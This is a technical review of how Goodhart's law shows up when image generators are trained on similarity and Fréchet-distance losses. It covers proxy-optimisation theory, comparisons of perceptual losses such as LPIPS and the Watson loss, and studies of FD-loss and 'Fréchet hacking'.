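*Goodhart's law* is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. The one closest to blind spots is *extremal Goodhart*, in which a proxy works well on typical cases but strong optimisation leads to very untypical ones, often with little or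 no warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model one version of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, each with a lowest possible value. True utility and resource use both increase with every attribute, and resource use must stay within a limit. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest. They prove that if full optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were any higher, an optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher. In the capacity example, $b$ ends at 0 for the same reason.

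Their main theorem is that fully optimising the proxy pushes true utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Compactness here means roughly that no attribute can change without limit unless the state becomes infeasible or its utility falls below that level.

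| Assumption | Does it hold for image generators? |
|---|---|
| The proxy omits a quality completely | For exact blind spots, yes. LPIPS gives many changes a tiny weight instead |
| Past some point, more of one quality means less of another | When capacity is short |
| More of each quality is always better | For accuracy, yes. Contrast and sharpness can be excessive |
| Optimisation continues until the proxy can't improve | Not strictly, because training stops earlier |
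| The omitted quality can fall as far as the theorem needs | Only within limits, because pixel values have a fixed range |

The last row matters most. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the theorem shows only that harm would follow if the lower limits were low enough, and that its compactness condition excludes any utility with a worst possible value. Images have a worst case, so the claim about unlimited harm doesn't apply to them. Neth also notes that optimising a proxy can leave things better than they were at the start. In the capacity example, the final loss of 100 is twice that of an even split but half the 200 of a generator that has not yet used any capacity. Neither objection refutes the argument that omitted qualities fall to their minimum.

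A proxy that includes every quality can still lead to bad results. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute but weigh them wrongly. They call a state efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and show that for any efficient state, however bad by the true standard, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the capacity example, maximising $2a + b$ gives $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, as if the proxy had ignored $b$. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely.

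The likelihood of harm may depend on the measure's rare, extreme errors. Suppose we keep only images with very high scores, where each score $M = G + \xi$ is the sum of true quality $G$ and the measure's error $\xi$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, a result by Majka and El-Mhamdi implies that about 80% of a very high score reflects true quality. Quality therefore keeps rising with the score, although the correlation between the two fades among the top-scoring images.

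If huge errors are much more common than huge values of $G$, the highest scores come mainly from error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that further optimisation can then be useless or harmful, depending on how common the extreme errors are. These models apply only loosely to generators, because they assume selection from a fixed population and scores that can rise without limit, while a distance can't go below zero.

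A weak enough optimiser can still benefit from a poor proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for any limit on how much information a proxy carries about the true goal, some proxy improves on current performance if the optimiser's abilities are sufficiently restricted. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that with general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. With image generators, people can at least look at the pictures during training. The training loss doesn't show when to stop. In the capacity example, it falls smoothly from 25 to 0 while the true loss doubles.

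## Comparing similarity measures as training losses

Researchers can test whether images look better or only score better by training the same generator on several similarity measures and looking at the results. Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions about LPIPS.

### Watson's model of vision

In 2020, Czolbe and colleagues argued that recognition features are the wrong basis for training a generator. They instead adapted Watson's perceptual model, the block-based measure from image compression. It estimates how visible each error is, accounting for the fact that people are more sensitive to some patterns than to others, are less sensitive in bright areas, and tend to overlook an error in a pattern that is already strong.

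The model describes each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, as JPEG does. If $C_{ijk}$ is the strength of pattern $(i,j)$ in block $k$ of the original and $C'_{ijk}$ its strength in the altered image, the distance is

$$D = \left( \sum_{i,j,k} \left| \frac{C_{ijk} - C'_{ijk}}{S_{ijk}} \right|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is usually 4 and $S_{ijk}$ is a visibility threshold. The threshold takes three steps to compute:

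- A fixed table gives a basic threshold $T_{ij}$ for each pattern.
- *Brightness masking* multiplies it by $(C_{00k}/\bar C_{00})^{0.649}$, where the fraction is the block's brightness relative to the whole image. In a block twice as bright as average, every threshold is 57% higher. Call the result $T^L_{ijk}$.
- *Contrast masking* raises the threshold further if the original already contains a lot of the pattern: $S_{ijk} = \max\left(T^L_{ijk},\; |C_{ijk}|^{0.7}\,(T^L_{ijk})^{0.3}\right)$.

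Suppose $T^L$ is 1 and the generator gets the strength of one pattern wrong by 10. If the original block doesn't contain the pattern at all, $S$ is 1 and the error is ten times the threshold. If the original contains it at a strength of 32, $S$ is about 11.3 and the same error is below the threshold. The sum raises each error, divided by its threshold, to the fourth power, so the first adds about 16,000 times as much as the second.

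Czolbe and colleagues made several changes to turn this model into a training loss. The most important was to use the Fourier transform, which describes each wave by its amplitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests are). If a wave that repeats every 8 pixels moves sideways by one pixel, its amplitude stays the same and its phase changes by 45 degrees. The new loss applies Watson's formula to the amplitudes and adds a separate, weighted penalty for differences in phase, so it can penalize small shifts only lightly. Because the amplitudes and phases together determine every pixel of a block, the loss has no exact blind spots as long as the weights are positive.

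To stop a generator from exploiting the fixed blocks, the program shifts the whole grid during training by a random offset of up to four pixels in each direction. On average, this has the same effect as SSIM's sliding window.

With its standard settings, the model also underestimated differences between images with a lot of fine detail. This helps compression save space by dropping noisy detail, but it could lead a generator to produce too much noise. Czolbe and colleagues therefore fitted the thresholds, exponents and weights to the human choices in the 2AFC data used to train LPIPS. The fitted model has fewer than 150 parameters, while the LPIPS versions they compared it with have more than 1,000.

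### Digits and faces

The generators in this study were *variational autoencoders*. Training pushes their codes towards a simple known distribution, so that decoding a random code produces a new image. One model learned handwritten digits from MNIST with a code of only 2 numbers, and the other learned 64×64-pixel celebrity faces from CelebA with a code of 256.

Czolbe and colleagues trained both models on five losses, four of which appear below. The fifth, which adjusts its own parameters during training, gave results similar to SSIM's.

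| Training loss | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Watson loss, Fourier version | Natural and always readable | No blur and few artifacts, but skin too smooth |
| SSIM | Readable, with slightly softer edges | Realistic eyes and mouths, but hair very blurry or missing |
| LPIPS with VGG | Unnatural | Accurate strands of hair, skin flaws and reflections, but strong grid patterns |
| LPIPS with SqueezeNet | Unrecognisable | Very strong artifacts |

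The 2AFC test ranked the Watson loss and the two versions of LPIPS in the opposite order. LPIPS with SqueezeNet agreed best with people's choices, followed by LPIPS with VGG and then the Watson loss, which was still well ahead of SSIM and pixel distance. The top three had all been fitted to the same human choices, so a difference in data can't explain the reversal.

Czolbe and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that recognition networks learn to ignore noise, blur and other flaws, and that a decoder can exploit these areas of "blindness". They found individual 2AFC examples in which LPIPS underrated noise or blur that people objected to. The second is that a measure with many fitted weights adapts closely to the photos and distortions in the 2AFC data and works less well on anything else. This seems plausible for the digits, because digits on a plain background are very different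 from those photos. The first explanation fits the faces better. Training with the VGG version of LPIPS reproduced fine details very accurately but still produced a grid pattern, which is hard to explain if the measure doesn't work on faces.

But the experiment doesn't isolate invariance as the cause. The losses differ in many other ways, and nobody compared two versions of one network that differed only in their tolerance of noise. The other limits are also serious:

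- The researchers judged the images by eye, and they also chose an important training setting for each loss by looking at samples from short runs.
- The models were small, even for 2020.
- LPIPS had no pixel term to support it, although Czolbe and colleagues themselves note that losses based on deep networks benefit from one.

The study shows that LPIPS can be a bad loss on its own, but it provides little evidence about the mixed losses that most people use.

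The Watson loss also needed less time and memory than LPIPS with VGG. For 500 gradient steps on batches of 128 colour images, it took 16.2 seconds and 114 MB, compared with 56.8 seconds and 2,214 MB. That is 3.5 times as fast, although the paper's text gives the factor as six. LPIPS with SqueezeNet was slightly faster, at 14.1 seconds, but used more memory than the Watson loss.

### Recovering a photo with 17 measures

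Ding and colleagues (2021) started with the recovery test described earlier, in which the computer directly adjusts the pixels of random noise or a JPEG copy to recover the original photo.

In every case the final image scored much better than the starting image. Measures built on one-to-one maps, including MS-SSIM, DISTS and NLPD (which compares local brightness and contrast at several scales), recovered the photo. Many others made the JPEG copy look worse, including DeepIQA and PieAPP, two networks trained to predict human judgments of quality.

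Searches using the many-to-one measures generally recovered more of the photo's structure when they started from the JPEG copy than when they started from noise. Ding and colleagues point out that the JPEG copy already has roughly the right brightness in each area. Blind spots could explain the difference. If many images score as perfect, the starting point determines which of them the search reaches, as in the four-pixel example. But some of the searches may instead have got stuck before reaching the best possible score.

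### Training networks with 11 measures

Since a generator can't set each pixel freely, Ding and colleagues also selected 11 measures and trained networks with them on four tasks:

- removing strong noise
- removing blur from camera shake or motion
- enlarging photos to four times their width and height (super-resolution)
- compressing photos to about a quarter of a bit per pixel

Each network trained first on absolute pixel error and then on its assigned measure alone. The experiment took 44 networks and about 1,000 hours of GPU time.

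To check that training had worked, the researchers scored all the networks with all 11 measures. The network trained on a measure should score best on that measure, and 43 of the 44 did. The exception, a deblurring network trained on absolute pixel error, came second. Failed optimisation is therefore unlikely to explain the bad images in this study.

Then 25 people compared the results. They saw the original photo between two outputs and chose the better one, with as much time as they wanted and the option to zoom in. There were 4,400 pairs, made from 20 photos, and at least five people judged each pair. The researchers converted the choices into a score $\mu$ for each loss with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer output $i$ to output $j$ with probability

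$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{e^{\mu_i} + e^{\mu_j}}$$

A lead of 1 means that people prefer the output about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The table's second column gives each measure's rank correlation with human ratings in TID2013, a standard database of 3,000 distorted images. The other columns give the human scores for the networks trained with that measure as the loss.

| Training loss | Agreement with ratings | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
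|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | −0.44 | −1.73 | −1.81 | −2.00 |
| FSIM | 0.851 | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| GMSD | 0.823 | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| NLPD | 0.808 | 0.37 | −0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| MAD | 0.740 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.725 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −2.04 | −4.26 |
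| LPIPS with VGG | 0.670 | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| VIF | 0.654 | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| Absolute pixel error | not given | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |

DISTS and LPIPS were clearly the best losses for three of the four tasks, and DISTS was significantly better than LPIPS only in super-resolution. For denoising, MS-SSIM and absolute pixel error were best, though by small margins. The researchers had designed DISTS themselves, but the viewers didn't know the purpose of the study.

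Absolute pixel error, the simplest loss in the study, did surprisingly well. Six of the other ten measures scored below it in all four tasks, and MS-SSIM was never significantly better.

### Artifacts typical of each measure

Many of the images had flaws that Ding and colleagues could trace to something the measure leaves out:

| Flaw | Training losses | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing (faint echoes alongside edges) | FSIM, VSI, GMSD | They rely heavily on how steeply brightness changes and give too little weight to brightness itself |
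| White dots | MAD | It summarises texture with a few simple statistics, which unnatural patterns can also match |
| Exaggerated contrast | VIF | The formula rewards extra contrast, as in VMAF |
| Wrong brightness or colour | GMSD, MS-SSIM, NLPD | GMSD discards brightness, and the other two treat red, green and blue separately |
| Blur | Absolute pixel error, MS-SSIM, NLPD | The network averages over the possible answers |

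A one-to-one map isn't enough to make a similarity measure a good training loss, because averaging can cause blur even without a blind spot. NLPD recovered the photo perfectly in the first test, but as a training loss it did worse than absolute pixel error in every task.

LPIPS and DISTS kept fine detail but sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where it could be mistaken for texture. This is probably why they didn't lead in denoising, and it is consistent with Hammou and colleagues' finding that LPIPS handles faint patterns on plain backgrounds poorly.

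Ding and colleagues caution that the particular flaws may depend on the network design, the starting point and the optimiser.

### Agreement with ratings is a poor guide

VSI agrees best with human ratings of the measures in the table and LPIPS is among the worst, but this agreement is a poor guide to which measure to train on. Across the ten measures with a figure in the second column, the rank correlation between that figure and the human scores is about −0.4 for deblurring, −0.3 for denoising and almost zero for the other two tasks. Ten measures are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but it clearly isn't strongly positive.

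On a database of super-resolution results, PieAPP agreed with human ratings better than any of the 12 other measures Ding and colleagues tried, but it is also one of the two rating-trained networks that made the JPEG copy worse.

The choice of rated images matters a lot when testing a measure. TID2013 contains artificial distortions such as added noise, blur and JPEG compression. When Ding and colleagues had each measure rank the outputs of the 11 networks for a task, most rankings agreed only weakly with the human ranking. LPIPS did much better, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86, and so did DISTS except in denoising. This suggests testing a measure on images from networks trained on many different losses. Even that wouldn't guarantee finding the better loss. The 2AFC data also contains outputs of trained networks, yet LPIPS with SqueezeNet scored higher on it than the version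 that made the better loss.

One likely reason LPIPS with VGG did so well here and so badly in the study by Czolbe and colleagues is the first stage of training. After training on absolute pixel error, a network already gets brightness and colour roughly right, and training on LPIPS then has to sharpen the result. If LPIPS gives little gradient along some direction, the network may keep most of what it learned about that direction in the first stage. The tasks here are also easier in one respect, because a blurry photo contains far more information about the right answer than a code of 2 or 256 numbers. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is partly guesswork.

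LPIPS misses some artificial patterns but can detect others, including ones caused by training on other measures. *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?* (2024) tested measures that rate an image without comparing it to an original. The researchers further trained a network that had been trained on a pixel loss, adding one of these measures to the loss. Most of the measures improved their own scores, in one case by 83%, but nearly all of them caused faint noise or artificial patterns, and LPIPS scores tended to get worse. Adding LPIPS to the loss stopped that decline and reduced the patterns.

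### Feature losses in recent pixel generators

Experiments from 2026 mostly support both parts of this explanation. For generators that output pixels, a feature loss from a ready-made network works badly alone but very well alongside a pixel loss.

The clearest comparison comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who trained a text-to-image generator with 1.1 billion parameters on several losses. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, predicting the finished image at each step. During training, the loss compares that prediction with the real image. The table gives the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features (lower is better). SigLIP 2 is a network trained on images with captions, and LILIE is an image encoder the researchers built for this purpose.

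| Features used in the loss | Alone | With a pixel loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.84 |
| LPIPS | 158.45 | 48.65 |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.01 | 47.88 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161.15 | 52.55 |
| LILIE | 55.78 | 53.01 |

A generator trained only to match DINOv2 features scores very poorly even on a distance that uses DINOv2 features. The way it generates images may explain this. During training, the network's inputs are only mixtures of noise and real images, but during generation, each step builds on the network's own earlier predictions. If those predictions contain patterns that barely affect DINOv2 features, the next step gets an input unlike anything in training, and errors can build up. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

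The two columns differ in more than the pixel loss. In the mixed runs, the ready-made features counted only when the input was less than 70% noise. Ma and colleagues introduced this limit because feature losses at high noise levels made the generated images less varied. In the runs without a pixel loss, the features counted at every noise level and had a much larger weight. The DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 runs also switched to a different distance formula. Some of the failure could come from these changes.

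With this limit and a pixel loss in place, adding LPIPS reduced the FID of Ma and colleagues' generator from 23.67 to 10.00, and adding a DINOv2 loss as well reduced it to 7.46. The images also looked sharper. But part of the benefit may just be faster learning, because when Agarwal and colleagues trained for twice as long, the advantage of adding LPIPS shrank from 18 points to 10.

These studies rely on automatic scores, mainly Fréchet distances, so they can't replace the human comparisons by Ding and colleagues. They also don't include the Watson loss.

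### An invertible feature loss

LILIE is the only measure in the last table that beats the pixel loss on its own. It turns an image into an equally large set of numbers from which the image can be computed exactly, so different images always get different numbers. To train it, Agarwal and colleagues added noise to these numbers and had a language model write the image's caption from the result. LILIE therefore learned to make the content that matters for a caption stand out from the noise.

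This fits Ding and colleagues' recommendation that future measures use one-to-one maps. However, two control experiments with a smaller generator (700 million parameters) show that this property isn't enough.

In the first, the researchers trained the encoder without noise. It was just as invertible but worked very badly as a loss. The Fréchet distance was 1,502 with this loss alone and between 1,833 and 2,165 when they combined it with a pixel loss, compared with 115 for the pixel loss alone. Adding a pixel loss therefore doesn't fix every feature loss, at least at the weights they tried. One possible reason is that an invertible map can still shrink some image changes almost to nothing and greatly magnify others, which gives the same kind of uneven sensitivity that Kettunen and colleagues measured in LPIPS.

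In the second, they kept the noise but replaced the captions with random words. Adding the resulting loss to the pixel loss gave a distance of 82.06, slightly worse than the 80.24 from the pixel loss alone. With real captions, the distance was 65.86. Both versions were invertible, so the difference clearly depended on what the encoder had learned to emphasise.

### Tokenizers

A *tokenizer* is an autoencoder that compresses images into short codes, which a second network then learns to generate. The advice to include a pixel loss doesn't always hold for tokenizers. *FeaTok* found that, for three pretrained networks, tokenizers did better when their codes were trained on a feature loss alone than on a pixel loss alone or on both.

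They reproduced the original pixels less accurately. With DINOv3 features, the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 20.61 to 17.45 decibels, or roughly twice the squared pixel error. But a tokenizer for image generation doesn't have to copy each photo exactly, and a Fréchet distance for the reconstructed images improved for three of the four networks tested.

This counterexample is weaker than it seems. The feature loss in *FeaTok* compares features that a separate decoder rebuilds from the code, not the pixels of an output image, so a decoder can't lower this loss by adding a grid pattern to the picture. The pixel loss remains but doesn't affect the code.

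*Flow to the Mode* (2025) describes a tokenizer trained with feature losses on its output. In the first stage of training, LPIPS with VGG worked better than a loss based on a ResNet, although other researchers had found the ResNet loss effective. The second stage lasted only about one pass through the data, and the researchers stopped it early "to counteract eventual reward hacking", in which the score rises without a real improvement.

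## When the Fréchet distance becomes the loss

Most of the losses discussed so far compare an output with one particular real image. A generator that starts from random noise has no such image to match, so researchers usually judge its outputs as a group, by their FID. FID was used almost only for evaluation until April 2026, when a practical way to train generators on it directly became available. It is therefore a good test of what happens when a score becomes the training target.

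### The formula and what it leaves out

For FID, the features are the 2,048 numbers that Inception computes just before its class scores. If the real images' features have the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated images' features have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, the Fréchet distance is

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left( \Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2} \right)$$

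With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

The Fréchet distance doesn't measure anything that the features drop. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values but only 2,048 features, so by the same calculation as for JLD, about 99% of the pixel directions leave the features unchanged to first order.

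The Fréchet distance also ignores everything about the features except their mean and covariance. Suppose a feature is 0 for cats and 2 for dogs, and the real photos are half cats and half dogs. The feature's mean and standard deviation are both 1. A generator whose features follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect score, although 68% of its images fall between 0 and 2 and may show something between a cat and a dog. The formula gives the exact distance between two bell curves, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) cites tests showing that the Inception features of standard datasets don't follow a bell curve. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) warns that a generator can therefore match the mean and covariance and still produce flawed images.

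### Lowering FID without changing an image

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* how far these omissions can be exploited. They made 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a well-known generator of the time, and gave each image a weight. They then used gradient descent to adjust the weights, but not the images or the generator, to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities.

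This reduced FID from 5.30 to 1.78 for pictures of faces and from 12.96 to 3.59, a drop of 72%, for pictures of places. The images with the largest weights still contained about as many visible flaws as those with the smallest, although improvements of that size should be obvious to anyone who looks at the pictures. When the same distance was computed as a check on the features of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, it fell by only 4% for faces and 11% for places.

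This happens because Inception's last features are one simple step away from its scores for the ImageNet categories, and ImageNet has no category for people. For face photos, FID is most sensitive to regions outside the face, where Inception detects things like seat belts and bow ties. Just matching how often each category was Inception's top prediction lowered FID by about 10%.

This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with a discriminator built on an ImageNet network, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, even though it distorted faces much more. People preferred StyleGAN2's faces, and the CLIP-based distance also ranked them higher. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and tracking a single run, but less so for comparing generators of different designs.

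### How FD-loss works

The formula is differentiable, so in principle it could always have been used as a loss. But a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, and a training step usually handles about a thousand, which is too few for the covariance of 2,048 features to have full rank. Carrying gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much memory and computation.

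Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using many images for the statistics and few for the gradient. Their method, FD-loss, is for post-training, which means further training of a finished generator:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real photos' features once. Training doesn't need the photos after that.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the unmodified generator to get starting values for its statistics.
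3. At each step, generate a batch of 1,024 new images and compute their features.
4. Mix the batch into a running average, $\mu_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu_g + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$. Do the same for the average products of pairs of features, from which the covariance follows.
5. Compute the Fréchet distance from the running averages. Carry the derivatives back through the current batch only, and treat everything older as constant.

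FD-loss combines several networks by dividing each network's distance by its current value and adding the results. Without this division, the network with the largest distance would dominate the sum.

The running average is essential. When Yang and colleagues estimated the statistics from each batch alone, training worsened the FID of a small version of pixel MeanFlow from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running average, training improved it to 0.81.

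The gradient of this loss differs from that of LPIPS or pixel error in an important way. For a single feature whose value is $f_i$ in image $i$, and $N$ equally weighted images, it is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{FD}}{\partial f_i} = \frac{2}{N} \left[ (\mu_g - \mu_r) + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)\, \frac{f_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g} \right]$$

In the earlier example, the real mean is 5 and the generated mean is 4. For an image with $f_i = 5$, the bracket is −1 − 1 = −2, so training pushes the feature up even though it already equals the real mean. For an image with $f_i = 3$, the bracket is −1 + 1 = 0, so training leaves the feature as it is. The loss moves each image in whatever way brings the statistics of the whole set closer to the target, without comparing the image with a correct version of itself. A flaw that moves those statistics in the right direction therefore lowers the loss.

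### FID below that of real photos

With FD-loss on Inception features, the largest pixel MeanFlow model reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. FID is normally measured here against the ImageNet training set, and 50,000 real photos from the separate validation set score 1.68. A generator that produced perfect new photos would presumably score about the same as the validation photos, so lowering the score from 1.68 to 0.72 probably doesn't make images more realistic.

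Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the distance that the validation photos get. For a network with features $\phi$, the *normalised ratio* is

$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated images, training photos})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation photos, training photos})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training photos as other real photos are. FDr⁶ is the average ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt-V2, DINOv2, SigLIP 2, CLIP and MAE (which learned by filling in hidden parts of photos). Other researchers have begun to use such averages. For example, *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports one over five networks and one over six.

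The next table shows how post-training changes both scores. JiT is a generator that normally takes 50 steps to produce an image, and FD-loss reduces this to one. B is the smallest size and H the largest. "Three networks" means Inception, SigLIP 2 and MAE together.

| Generator | Original: FID / FDr⁶ | Trained on Inception: FID / FDr⁶ | Trained on three networks: FID / FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel MeanFlow B | 3.31 / 13.70 | 0.77 / 10.66 | 0.85 / 3.50 |
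| Pixel MeanFlow H | 2.29 / 6.87 | 0.72 / 4.86 | 0.77 / 1.89 |
| JiT-B | 3.71 / 15.65 | 0.76 / 22.48 | 1.00 / 5.53 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 / 7.66 | 0.72 / 10.18 | 0.75 / 2.65 |

Training on Inception alone brings every model to almost the same FID. The six-network score, FDr⁶, also improves for pixel MeanFlow but gets worse for JiT. JiT-B has one of the best FIDs in the table and by far the worst FDr⁶.

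The likely reason is the starting point. Pixel MeanFlow already produces good images in one step, so FD-loss only has to adjust them. JiT produces little more than noise in one step (the L size has an FID of 292), so it has to relearn how to make an image with only Inception statistics as a guide. It resembles the networks trained on LPIPS from scratch, while pixel MeanFlow resembles those trained on pixel error first. Yang and colleagues also suggest that Inception features may not be strong enough for the harder task.

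JiT got worse according to some of the six networks' ratios, but not all. For JiT-H, the MAE ratio rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and the SigLIP 2 ratio from 11.91 to 20.70, but the ConvNeXt-V2 and CLIP ratios improved slightly.

### What viewers preferred

Automatic scores can't determine whether the images look better, so Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people, who cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, a participant saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category, without knowing their source, and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie.

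They preferred the post-trained version to the original for all three kinds of generator in the study, including JiT, whose original version took 50 steps to make each image. The best generator, a post-trained pixel MeanFlow model of the largest size with an FID of 0.77, still lost to real photos. Its FDr⁶ of 1.89 at least correctly ranks it below the photos.

Every post-trained model in this study was trained on three networks. Viewers did not judge the versions trained on Inception alone, so the claim that JiT-B looks worse after that training is based on FDr⁶. Yang and colleagues judged by eye that training pixel MeanFlow on Inception improved its images, but that training on newer networks produced better object structure despite a much higher FID.

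### What each network's features reward

Yang and colleagues trained the small pixel MeanFlow model on several networks' features, separately and in combination. The table gives the normalised ratios. CLIP was not part of the loss, so it is a held-out measure.

| Features in the loss | Inception | ConvNeXt-V2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
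| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2 and Inception | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

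In each network's column, the model trained on that network alone has the best ratio. Training on Inception cuts the Inception ratio to less than a quarter of its value before post-training but lowers the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 lowers the CLIP ratio by a third to a half but makes FID worse than before, so selecting models by FID would rule out all three.

Combining networks mostly keeps the gains from each one. Adding Inception to SigLIP 2 reduces the Inception ratio from 4.60 to 0.53 but raises the CLIP ratio from 10.84 to 13.75, so the better FID seems to come with somewhat worse results elsewhere. Adding MAE as well lowers the CLIP ratio to 9.81, the lowest in the table.

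FDr⁶ is imperfect evidence for the combination because half of its networks are in the loss. An average over the other three (ConvNeXt-V2, DINOv2 and CLIP) is a fairer check. With longer training, this average fell from 11.82 to 4.49 for this generator and from 15.06 to 8.45 for JiT-B, so a good part of the gain carries over to features outside the loss.

Even these three are not fully independent. CLIP and SigLIP 2 both learned from captioned images, which may be why training on SigLIP 2 lowers the CLIP ratio so much. Pixel MeanFlow's original training included a perceptual loss on ConvNeXt-V2, which is probably why its ConvNeXt-V2 ratio was already low.

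FDr⁶ also weights its networks very unevenly. For the original model, SigLIP 2 and CLIP together account for two thirds of the total, and Inception for about 2%. Yang and colleagues stress that the score depends on the choice of networks and doesn't replace human judgment. They also believe all six networks miss some of the flaws in their images.

### Fréchet hacking

Yang and colleagues tested how far they could push Inception's scores without regard for how the images looked. They trained the small pixel MeanFlow model at 100 times the usual learning rate, optimising both FID and the Inception Score, which is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the set covers many categories. The model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photos. Its FID was 2.09, better than the original model's 3.31, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious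 artifacts, and its FDr⁶ was 50.66.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use the term *Fréchet hacking* for this kind of failure, in which the distance in the loss keeps falling while the images, or the distances computed from other networks' features, stop improving or get worse. Their most direct evidence comes from freezing the same small pixel MeanFlow model and learning a single noise pattern to add to all its images, with FID as the only objective. The noise lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it is plainly visible.

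One fixed pattern can shift the average features of the whole set and so lower the Fréchet distance, even though it can't correct flaws that differ in every image, such as a misshapen dog or a missing wheel. The pattern is the clearest case in this literature of a flaw that improves the score. A generator could also learn it easily, because the gradient for it points the same way in every image.

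That doesn't prove that generators do learn it. To check, Gao and colleagues followed JiT-B while it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Hacking would look like this, but the result comes from one run and one held-out network, and the increase in the CLIP ratio is modest. Yang and colleagues' results point in the same direction. When they computed the statistics from a queue of 500,000 partly outdated images, FID still improved from 3.31 to 1.22, while FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 17.67.

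Gao and colleagues also report pronounced artifacts in images from generators trained with FD-loss on three networks. They chose the examples to show the advantage of their own remedy, which adds a network that adapts during training. They didn't run a test with viewers.

In another experiment, they trained JiT-B on the three frozen networks for longer than usual, and FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr⁶ from 5.53 to 7.70. The average for the three networks outside the loss barely changed (8.45 to 8.63), so the average for the three in the loss must have risen from about 2.6 to 6.8. This probably isn't hacking, because a generator that exploits its loss should do better on it. The optimisation itself seems to have gone wrong. The experiment does show that more training on the same networks isn't always useful.

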